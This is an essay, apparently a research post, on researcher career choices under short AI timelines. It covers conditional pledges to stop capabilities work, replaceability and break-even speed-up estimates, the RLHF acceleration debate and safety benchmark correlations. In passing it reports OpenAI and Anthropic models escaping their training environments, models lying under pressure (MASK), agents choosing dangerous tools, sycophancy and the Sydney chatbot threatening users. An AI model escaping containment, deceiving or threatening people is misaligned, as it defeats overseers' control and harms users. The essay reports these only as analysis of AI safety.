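Under a conditional pledge, researchers would promise to stop capabilities work once enough others had promised the same. Until then, everyone would carry on as before. Economists call this an assurance contract. It could help people who would gladly stop with many others but think stopping alone would achieve nothing.

Suppose 800 capabilities researchers would each stop if enough others did. The first 100 will stop if at least 100 people do, another 300 if at least 500 do, and the last 400 only if all 800 do. If the first 100 resign on their own, too few people have stopped to meet anyone else's condition. If all 800 write down their conditions in advance, the organisers can see that everyone would be willing to stop together. The number of resignations can therefore be 100 or 800, even though the researchers' beliefs are the same.

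The arrangement is fragile. If one of the last 400 backs out, only 799 remain, so the other 399 are free to go back to work. If they do, the remaining 400 are below the threshold for the group of 300, and the total falls to 100 again. Organisers could reduce this danger by setting one threshold well below the number who have signed. They could also keep names secret until enough people join, which would matter to anyone who was afraid to sign the July statement.

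A pledge works only if people would prefer to stop once others do. The Axios headline calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing whatever the others choose, even though all would be better off if all stopped. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a pledge without enforcement fails because every company gains by breaking it. Some employees seem to be in a different position. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic commented, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally. Neither comment suggests a wish to keep going after everyone else had stopped.

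However, "everyone" may include people whom a pledge can't reach. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, supports pacing but doesn't want the United States to slow down while competitors advance. Someone who shares his view wouldn't stop even if every signatory at the four big companies did, because researchers in China would still be working. The pledge also needs a separate threshold for each company, because almost half of the July signatures came from Anthropic. A single total of 800 might mostly stop Anthropic and leave its competitors further ahead.

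Benton notes that companies would currently risk breaking antitrust law if they agreed to restrain themselves together. A pledge among employees might avoid this risk, but a court might not treat a joint stoppage by staff differently, especially if executives signed the pledge. Shorter timelines make the pledge more attractive because a treaty would take longer, but they also leave less time to collect signatures.

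### What the departures changed

The most visible effect of the 2024 resignations was a loss of safety staff at OpenAI. Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and about 16 were left by August 2024. He described the departures as people "individually giving up", not a coordinated protest. Lawfare reported that OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team after Leike and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever resigned. OpenAI also disbanded the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left.

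OpenAI chose to close those teams, and might have closed them even if their leaders had stayed. Some of the staff continued their work elsewhere, so the world lost less safety research than OpenAI did. OpenAI also kept doing safety research, and the July 2026 list includes its head of safety and several of its alignment researchers. But the short-term record from 2024 is discouraging for anyone who hopes a resignation will prompt an employer to hire more safety researchers.

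Coxon's resignation drew 169 million views within five days, by paddo's count, compared with 6 million for Leike's announcement and about 1 million for that of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. paddo doesn't think Coxon's message explains the gap, since others had said much the same for two years. This time, senior people who still worked at the companies publicly agreed. Hubinger gave his estimate of the risk of extinction, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution". The attention was also partly planned, since the Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before the first post.

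These responses are the effect we can most confidently trace to a resignation. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks wrote his own account of the danger in response to Coxon, and Benton says the resignation made him want to explain his departure sooner. Without Coxon, the public would probably have learned less about how worried the staff were, or learned it later.

Coxon's effect on what the companies did is much harder to show. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after the resignation and told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. As paddo observes, they agreed on the danger but not on what to do. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training. The essay is also long enough that Amodei may have started it before Coxon quit.

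The steps that OpenAI and Anthropic took to pause training over the summer can't have been a response to Coxon, because they came first. It is also hard to separate the effect of staff protests on Congress from the effect of the incidents. When Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman, endorsed the statement in August, Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026) cited the escape of OpenAI and Anthropic models from their training environments as a reason for mandatory rules. Anthropic delayed its next training run in late November, 12 weeks after Coxon left, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

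Robinson's departure is too recent, and too close to other events, to judge. Bot Mutiny notes that it followed reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information, though nobody has reported a connection. Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, calls him the latest in a line of tech employees to quit over AI safety. A series of resignations may worry managers more than a single one, because it makes hiring harder. Measuring the effect on hiring would require knowing how many candidates turned OpenAI down before and after October, and why.

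## How much one researcher's choice changes

Most researchers' job changes get no publicity, so their effect comes from the work they take up and the work they leave. If an engineer turns down a job at a frontier company to take a safety job, the company hires someone else and another applicant doesn't get the safety job. A researcher's marginal impact, which is the difference they make given everyone already at work, is usually much smaller than what they produce.

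### Two engineers and two jobs

Suppose a frontier company has one vacancy for making training more efficient and another for finding hidden deception in models. It has two candidates, Ada and Ben. The table gives how much useful work each would do in a year.

| Candidate | Efficiency job | Deception job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 10 | 8 |
| Ben | 8 | 2 |

Ada is the better engineer, but she should still take the safety job. If she works on efficiency and Ben does safety research on deception, the company gets 10 units of efficiency work and 2 of safety work. If they swap, it gets 8 of each. The swap loses 2 units of efficiency work and gains 6 of safety work, which is worthwhile unless a unit of efficiency work is worth more than three of safety work. Someone who thinks faster training is harmful would welcome both the drop in efficiency work and the increase in safety work.

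Ada has a comparative advantage in safety because she does four times as much safety work as Ben would, but only 1.25 times as much efficiency work.

Replaceability is how much of a person's work someone else would do if that person did not. Ada is 80% replaceable in the efficiency job, because Ben would do 8 of her 10 units. In the safety job, she is only 25% replaceable.

Filling a vacancy usually involves more than two people. If Ben leaves another AI company to take the job Ada turned down, that company has to replace him, and so on until someone joins from outside AI or a post stays empty. Ada's refusal therefore reduces capabilities work overall, even if the company that offered her the job is barely affected.

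Safety jobs vary a lot in how much difference one researcher makes by taking them. A programme that turns away most of its applicants can usually find a runner-up nearly as good as the person it chose. But an organisation such as METR, with far more promising projects than staff, may gain nearly everything a skilled recruit produces.

Short timelines make people slightly harder to replace because hiring takes time. Leaving a post empty for three months loses 8% of the work that could be done in it over three years, but less than 2% of the work that could be done over 15.

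### The break-even speed-up

Some jobs produce safety work but also bring AGI closer. Whether such a job increases the total safety work done before AGI depends on how much it speeds up AGI's arrival. The calculation below illustrates this with deliberately simple assumptions.

Let *N* be the number of safety workers and *T* the number of years until AGI. A new person adds *q* years of average safety work per year, after allowing for replaceability, and brings AGI forward by *d* years in total. They add *qT* person-years of safety work. But everyone else loses *d* years in which to work, which costs *Nd*. The two are equal when

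*d* = *qT* / *N*

With 2,000 safety workers, each day sooner that AGI arrives removes about five and a half person-years of safety work. If AGI is three years away, someone who adds one person-year of safety work per year therefore does more harm than good, by this measure, if they bring AGI forward by more than about 13 hours. If AGI is 15 years away, the threshold is a little under three days.

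On these assumptions, someone with short timelines should be much warier of a job that mixes safety and capabilities. But *d* might depend on *T*. If an engineer discovers a training method three days before someone else would have, the discovery can save about three days whether AGI is near or far. If the engineer instead makes a company's experiments run slightly faster, the time saved keeps growing for as long as the work continues.

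In the second case, let *s* be the fraction by which the person raises the pace of progress. When *s* is small, AGI arrives about *sT* years earlier, at a cost of *NsT*. Setting this equal to *qT* gives

*s* = *q* / *N*

*T* cancels out, so with 2,000 safety workers and *q* equal to 1, the break-even point is a 0.05% faster pace whether AGI is three years away or 15. Timelines therefore matter a great deal to this choice if a person's speed-up is a fixed number of days, but they don't matter if it is a fixed fraction.

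The formula also separates the benefit of leaving a capabilities job from the benefit of taking a safety job. If an engineer's work would bring AGI forward by a day without a replacement, but the engineer is 80% replaceable, leaving delays AGI by about five hours, which gives the safety field 1.1 more person-years. Three years in a safety job add another 3 if *q* is 1, so most of the benefit comes from the new job. If the runner-up for that job would have been 70% as good, *q* is 0.3 and the new job adds 0.9 person-years, so slightly more than half of the benefit comes from leaving the old one.

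### Growth, other harms and rivals

A growing safety field changes the result because the lost days come at the end, when the field is largest. At the 20% yearly growth in the earlier illustration, a field of 2,000 people grows to 2,880 in the third year and nearly 26,000 in the fifteenth.

| Assumption | Break-even, AGI in 3 years | Break-even, AGI in 15 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed number of days, no growth | 13 hours | 66 hours |
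| Fixed number of days, 20% growth | 9 hours | 5 hours |
| Fixed fraction, no growth | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Fixed fraction, 20% growth | 0.035% | 0.004% |

If the safety field is growing, someone who expects AGI in 15 years has more reason to worry about a small speed-up than someone who expects it in three. Diminishing returns don't change these thresholds, because the safety work gained and lost both count toward the same total before AGI.

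The last days of safety research might also be worth more than the average day, because researchers can then study nearly finished systems. If those days are worth twice the average, every threshold in the table halves.

The calculation counts lost safety work but leaves out other effects of a speed-up. Governments have less time to write laws or negotiate a treaty, and workers have less time to adapt. But people who expect AGI to cure diseases would count an earlier arrival as a benefit.

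It also leaves out rivals, who may copy a new method and so spread the speed-up, or hire more staff to compete. A careful company might also become more likely to win. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay, suggested that a company might expect an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly itself, but 60% if a competitor does. On those numbers, the company would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely.

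An individual engineer has far less influence on who wins. If their work raises the company's chance of winning by 0.01 percentage points, it raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.002 points. That might still matter, given the stakes, but the work's effect on safety or speed could easily be larger.

### What Anthropic's delay suggests about speed

Anthropic's recent decision to delay pretraining by at least six weeks gives a rough sense of how hard it is to change the date of AGI. According to Lifland, in the AI Futures Project's model this decision delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

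The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving the training method during the six weeks and use what they learn when the run starts. A commenter, Archimedes, suggested that the company may have finished pretraining other models and would use the time for their later training, as it might have done anyway. In that case, even an estimate of two days could be too high.

If the effect is proportional to the delay, each day a training run is delayed pushes back dangerous capabilities by one to two hours. If we treat those capabilities as AGI, an engineer would have to bring a run forward by 8 to 12 days to reach the 13-hour threshold. Someone who rescues a failing computer cluster might manage that, but most engineers probably don't, especially once we subtract what a replacement would have done.

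But some work affects the pace of research more directly than the start date of a run does. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland reports that a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

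Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model too, so their result checks the calculation but not the assumptions. Even the 60-day wait delays superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

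These delays are large for people who can influence a company's rules. A four-week delay gives a safety field of 2,000 people about 150 more person-years of work. Someone who raised the chance of such a delay by two percentage points would add as much safety time, on average, as they would by doing three years of ordinary safety work. They would find it very hard to know whether they had done so.

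Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety projects such as alignment. If they are as productive as the average safety worker, 100 people would do as much safety work in six to nine weeks as the field gains from two or three extra days. Newcomers may be slower at first, but if they stay for a year, their move could easily matter more than the pretraining delay, even without counting the capabilities work they leave undone.

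### How many capabilities researchers one safety researcher offsets

MATS, the safety training programme, has estimated that one additional median MATS scholar working on safety offsets the harm done by 5 to 10 additional median capabilities researchers. Its reasons were that most capabilities researchers work on things like image generation, which it thinks contribute little to AGI, and that safety has more easy discoveries left to make.

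The break-even formula shows what such a ratio depends on. Let *M* be the number of researchers whose work advances AGI, and suppose that 1% more of them would raise the pace by *a*%. Because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for the same chips, *a* is probably below 1. Each additional researcher then raises the pace by a fraction *a*/*M*. A safety worker offsets a fraction *q*/*N*, so the number of capabilities researchers that one safety worker offsets is

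*qM* / (*aN*)

With 10,000 capabilities researchers, 2,000 safety workers and *q* equal to 1, the ratio is 5 if *a* is 1 and 10 if *a* is 0.5. These inputs are guesses, so the match with MATS's range doesn't confirm its estimate. But in this formula, the ratio falls as safety becomes less neglected. If the number of safety workers doubled and nothing else changed, each would offset half as many capabilities researchers.

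One objection to MATS's view is that areas of AI research differ greatly in how much they contribute to AGI. MATS agrees, and says this supports its estimate because the median researcher works in an area that contributes little. But the median is then a poor guide for someone with an offer from a frontier company's pretraining team. If that person would contribute 50 times as much to AGI as the median capabilities researcher, offsetting them would take 5 to 10 MATS scholars.

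The estimate is therefore more useful for judging a training programme than for choosing between two specific jobs. A programme whose graduates mostly do safety work can still do more good than harm if a few take ordinary capabilities jobs, but it would take far fewer exceptional pretraining researchers to outweigh the benefit. MATS, which trains safety researchers, has an interest in the answer.

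### When AI does more of the research

Capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and research done by AI probably accounts for most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes these findings from METR's November investigation and gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for the speedup. The public can't check the findings closely because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

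Faster progress doesn't necessarily change which job is better. At twice the pace, a discovery that would have brought AGI forward by a day brings it forward by half a day. But the time left for safety work also halves, so the break-even comparison between the two jobs comes out the same.

Uneven automation can change the ranking. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines where agents still perform unevenly. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). An engineer who mainly watches training runs is becoming easier to replace, while one who writes inference code is still hard to replace.

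The overall success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours may overstate the agents' ability. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes these as tasks that researchers delegated, and people tend to delegate tasks they expect an agent to complete.

The need for human researchers may fall less in safety than in capabilities work. Designing evaluations is central to safety research, and METR found that none of the evaluations designed by AI were useful. In the earlier example, suppose an AI agent can do 9 units of the efficiency job but only 1 of the deception job. If the company would use the agent in Ada's place, she adds only 1 unit by working on efficiency, compared with 7 by working on deception.

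This is only a tendency, because capabilities researchers also have to choose research directions. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, is harder to use for tasks like this, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The safer conclusion is that people should move toward work requiring judgment that AI lacks. Such judgment exists in both fields but may be scarcer in safety.

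AI can also make a person's choice matter more. According to Udinmwen, some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. If those agents would otherwise go unused, a researcher who directs them well adds much more than one person's work to whichever field they choose. But if someone else would have used them equally well, the researcher adds little beyond their own judgment.

Computing power limits both fields. If experiments already have to wait for chips, another capabilities researcher will barely speed them up. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that the doubling of progress rules out the strongest version of this view, because more research labor has helped a great deal without computing power holding it back. Davidson still thinks it plausible that computing power will hold progress back later. An extra capabilities researcher would then matter less,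 but so would an extra safety researcher whose experiments need the same chips.

People's own research may matter for only a short time. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. If human safety research stopped mattering after that, someone starting now would add only about one person-year, and the break-even speed-up would fall to less than five hours. Naam casts doubt on this timeline by pointing out that from June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time inside the company grew much more slowly than METR-based extrapolations predicted.

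OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says such a researcher could also work on safety or alignment. People would still have decisions to make. According to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

If AI does much of the research, how companies divide its labor between capabilities and safety could matter more than any individual's hours. If a company's AI did as much research as 10,000 people, moving 1% of it to safety would add the equivalent of 100 safety researchers, assuming AI was equally good at both kinds of work. A capabilities manager may have more say over that 1% than a junior safety researcher. This gives a manager who is worried about safety a reason to stay in capabilities, but only if they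 would use their position to move work to safety.

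## Whether safety-minded researchers speed up capabilities

People who fear AGI may have helped to bring it closer. They have founded companies that train frontier models, invented methods that made those models useful, given the companies credibility and trained some of their staff. Most of this is documented, but it is much harder to show that AGI will arrive sooner as a result, because that depends on what other people would have done otherwise. ChatGPT is the most closely argued case. One well-informed person estimates that the speed-up was one to four weeks, and another estimates eight to 16 weeks.

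If safety work brings AGI forward by enough to outweigh its benefits, then moving into it is the wrong response to short timelines.

### Founding the companies

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, Legg called AI the number one risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. He also gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, then 17 years away, so he was worried without having short timelines.

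Sam Altman wrote in a February 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. That May, in an email to Elon Musk that later came out in a lawsuit, he said that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI from being developed, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December. Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues in 2021, partly to do safety research on frontier models. Worry about AGI therefore helped create at least two new competitors.

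Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligence for two decades, had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been exaggerating.

Founders also have reasons to emphasise noble motives. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Ryan Kidd of the safety training programme MATS said that companies work at the frontier mainly to make money. The host, Nathan Labenz, disagreed and thought OpenAI's aim of outcompeting human workers was ideological.

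Founding companies is probably the main way safety-minded researchers speed up capabilities, but nobody has a good estimate of the effect. Google researchers who weren't working on alignment introduced the transformer in 2017. Alec Radford's later use of transformers for generative pretraining, the method behind the GPT models, also had nothing to do with alignment. But Radford worked at OpenAI, and Google at first chose not to scale up language models aggressively, so without OpenAI the large models might have come noticeably later.

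### How learning from human feedback works

A newly pretrained language model predicts how a text will continue. Someone who asks it for the capital of France may get more quiz questions instead of an answer. Engineers can partly fix this with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and the model is trained to imitate those answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, instead uses people's choices between the model's own answers. A second model learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score, *r*. Engineers fit the scores so that the predicted chance of a person preferring answer *A* to answer *B* is

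1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance, and a lead of two points to 88%. The original model then writes many new answers, and engineers adjust it to increase the average value of

*r* − *β* × log(*p*(new) / *p*(old))

Here *p*(new) is the probability the model now gives its answer, *p*(old) is the probability it gave before this stage, and *β* sets the penalty for changing too much. Without the penalty, the model can drift toward strange answers that the second model overrates.

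Judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, so people can give feedback on tasks they couldn't do well themselves. Low scores also show the model what to avoid, which imitation doesn't do. This matters to a company that doesn't want its chatbot to insult customers. In OpenAI's 2022 tests of InstructGPT, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model had also received supervised fine-tuning, so feedback wasn't the only difference.

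### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano first wrote about this approach in 2015 and began working on it at OpenAI in 2017. Amodei, then his manager there, persuaded him to use real human feedback from the start instead of simulated feedback. Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, two months after ChatGPT's release.

He mainly argues that researchers need to build the simple solution before they can make progress on harder problems. He expected RLHF to fail when people can't tell whether an answer is good, and wanted to work on remedies such as debate between AI systems. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in how it would fail later. The remedies also needed the same machinery as RLHF.

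On the downsides of RLHF research, Christiano argued that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF commercially, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to them. He added that holding it back might have caused a sudden jump later, when people discovered how capable their models already were. One reader objected that it would be better still if people then decided not to rush.

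In a footnote added later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, though not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

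The strongest reply came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the site where the post appeared. He thought RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft that led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also doubted that others would soon have developed RLHF themselves, because the only capabilities-focused company to build its own RLHF system in the long gap between the two products was Anthropic, where many of the staff were the same people.

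Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use and designed for conversation, at a time when the public had no idea how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

Habryka and Christiano made some progress by putting numbers on their disagreement. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano had imagined a much smaller total and now found the $10 billion plausible. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra money was three to five times as likely to speed up AGI as other AI spending. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which by his estimate means RLHF sped up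 AGI by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano would attribute much less to it.

Christiano also objected that if every event had effects as large as Habryka claimed, they would add up to far more than the real variation in AI investment. This objection is weaker than it looks, because effects can cancel out or overlap. If 100 independent events each move investment up or down by $10 billion, the typical total swing is only $100 billion. And if a company needed both of its founders to exist, adding up the founders' effects counts the company twice.

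### Evidence from other chatbots

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, so comparing the two gives a rough test of RLHF's effect. Christiano had seen comparisons showing real but modest differences. One user who had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 found ChatGPT far better. But the newer models may also have had different pretraining data, so neither observation isolates the effect of RLHF.

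In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that threatened some users. Habryka relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and argued that the best alternative to RLHF had produced a commercially useless product. Others replied that the problem was bad training, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF didn't. Habryka offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

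The case that RLHF matters is probably strongest on reliability. A company can't sell a chatbot that is excellent on average but occasionally disastrous, and tests of average quality would miss the occasional disasters.

### Early weeks and late weeks

Another reader argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by speeding up capabilities if they wouldn't have. The reply was that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

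The benefit of doing RLHF early has turned out smaller than Christiano hoped. He underestimated by a factor of about 100 how large models would have to be for debate and similar methods to start working. He considers this the best argument that his work had little impact, because he could have studied something else while waiting for others to develop RLHF.

The harm from speeding up capabilities depends on which week of safety work is lost. Christiano thought that bringing a ChatGPT-like awakening forward by a week did little harm, because little work on AI risk was going on in any week of 2018. In the break-even calculation for individual engineers, the lost days instead come at the end, when the safety field is largest.

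If the safety field grows because people see what AI can do, bringing ChatGPT forward by a week also brings the field's growth forward by a week, so the week lost is an early one. With 100 people doing safety work at the time, the loss is about two person-years. If the field grows at its own pace regardless of AI progress, the lost week comes just before AGI, and a field of 2,000 people loses about 38 person-years of work.

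Kidd's account in The Cognitive Revolution supports the smaller figure. He says that safety research "really kicked into gear" after ChatGPT, and that one or two more years without it would have added an insignificant amount of safety work. Better models also made some safety research possible, including the first interesting experiments on debate. Still, Kidd is 50–50 on whether RLHF was worth it. He thinks someone else would soon have developed it, but would like to see how the world would look if it had come a year or two later.

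Christiano said the more serious argument against safety-minded people was that they helped train language models at all. Judging that argument means going back to the founding of OpenAI, where it is even harder to say what would have happened otherwise.

### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

A broader worry, beyond RLHF, is that much of what researchers call safety work is actually capabilities work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing* by checking whether more capable models automatically score better on safety benchmarks.

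The researchers collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the single weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This combination captured 71% of the variation, and each model's position on it became the model's capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores always meaning safer. A correlation of 100% would mean that both scores put the models in the same order.

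| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives preferred answers in conversation | 79% |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions, used in oversight research | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| TAP | Resists automated attempts to bypass safeguards | −43% |
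| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5%, so the first four safety benchmarks behaved much like additional capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half the safety benchmarks they examined did the same. They also found that arguments about which topics really concerned safety were a poor guide to the results.

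Small choices in measurement could decide the outcome. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure, while another is right 95% of the time and always says it is 95% sure. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, also rewards accuracy, so the first model gets 0.24 and the second about 0.05. In the language models, the Brier score correlated 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated only 20%.

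A high correlation shows that a bigger model will probably do better on the test, which a company could then advertise as progress on safety. It doesn't show that safety researchers speed up AGI. Scaling may solve some problems without researchers' help, so they can do more by working on problems that persist or get worse as models improve. The study left out several areas without established benchmarks, including transparency and the detection of hidden triggers.

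Later work has supported the distinction between what models know and how they behave. Ren also led *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Across 27 models, accuracy had an 87% correlation with training compute, but scaling didn't stop models from lying. None of the leading models tested was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents choose dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety.

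Correlations like these can be unstable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment scores among its original 21 models and −0.16 in a larger group of 40, although the uncertainty range for the second figure included the first. Among models from the same company, correlations between capability and safety averaged near zero. Models of similar capability from different companies had different safety scores, which suggests that developers' choices matter.

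These results support the defence of safety work, since researchers can improve important behaviour that more capability alone wouldn't improve. But a low correlation doesn't rule out a commercial effect. Making a model harder to misuse can let a company release it sooner, even if the model doesn't become smarter.

### Lending credibility

Safety researchers can also make a company look responsible. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which people treat ordinary capabilities research as safety research because a safety team or famous safety researcher produced it. That could help the company recruit people who would otherwise stay away.

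*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* criticises 80,000 Hours, the career-advice organisation, for listing positions at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety on its job board. Some of the positions looked like lobbying or engineering support. The critic had written to the staff nine months earlier to object that the board didn't warn applicants about the companies' past behaviour.

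The listings were real, but their effect on AGI is a guess without knowing how many people took capabilities jobs because of them and how good the people hired instead would have been. Credibility could also hurt a company, since a respected researcher's resignation is news partly because the researcher once vouched for the company.

### Where trained researchers go

Safety fellowships are easier to assess because they keep some records of their graduates. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and received 72 replies, a 46% response rate. Of those who replied, 49% worked or interned on AI alignment or control, and another 29% did independent alignment research. One person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities.

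Two more alumni from those programmes reported capabilities work after the cutoff for the survey's statistics, bringing the total to three. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, one did both alignment and pretraining there, and the third worked with startups intended to improve AI safety, according to MATS.

People doing capabilities work may have been less willing to answer the survey. A 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, 85 of whom didn't reply. If 10% of those 85 worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni would be about 6%. That is still low, but two people in pretraining could matter more than a dozen in ordinary capabilities jobs.

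More recent figures are similar. Among MATS alumni who graduated before 2025, 80% work directly in AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded active safety startups. Safety work here can include a job on a frontier company's safety team. MATS warns that engaged and successful graduates were more likely to respond to its 2025 survey of 123 alumni.

The Anthropic Fellows programme sends more people directly into a frontier company. Anthropic says that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company to work full-time on safety. The programme has also broadened, and USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in machine-learning systems and performance and in reinforcement learning, alongside safety and security. Skills in these added areas are very useful for capabilities work, so the outcomes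 of past cohorts may not predict what work new fellows go on to do.

These figures don't show what people would have done without the programme. Kidd (2023) argued in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* that most MATS scholars would have worked in AI anyway, because the typical scholar was already a graduate student in a technical subject. If so, MATS adds few people to AI as a whole and may move some from capabilities to safety. But it recruited largely through safety groups and forums, so many scholars might also have found safety jobs without it. The records are good evidence that safety fellowships aren't mainly training capabilities staff, but much weaker evidence of how much the fellowships change careers.

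### Whether a careful company raises standards elsewhere

Founders can argue that a safety-minded company does enough good through its influence on competitors to make up for speeding up capabilities. The best public evidence for this is the spread of written safety policies. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger precautions to more dangerous model abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

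The order in which companies published safety policies fits Anthropic's account of a race to the top, but outside pressure could also explain it. The nonprofit now called METR had been promoting such policies, and the British government asked companies to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023. Competitors might have written similar documents even if Anthropic hadn't existed. A company with a policy may also not follow it when doing so is expensive.

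RLHF is a clearer example of a safety method that spread, but it spread because it made products better. Expensive or slow methods are a harder test of whether other companies will adopt safety work. Kidd suggests that a company with a slightly worse but much safer model could show governments and insurers that its precautions were practical, leaving its rivals without an excuse for not taking them.

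Any benefit to standards also has to outweigh the harm from extra competition. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before a stronger one replaces it. Competition also gives companies a reason to move people and AI labour from safety to capabilities. No study has compared these losses with the gains from better standards, so the claim that Anthropic has done more good than harm in this way is still a judgment.

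### Rules for limiting the speed-up

The most common rule is not to publish discoveries that mainly help capabilities. 80,000 Hours asked 22 experts whether people worried about AI should take jobs that advance it, and *Anonymous advice* (Hilton, 2023) collects replies from 11 of them. At least one reply was written before GPT-4's release in March 2023. Four of the 11 experts advised against such work by default. One of them put the rule as "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting", and told readers to avoid releasing models or making AI companies look profitable.

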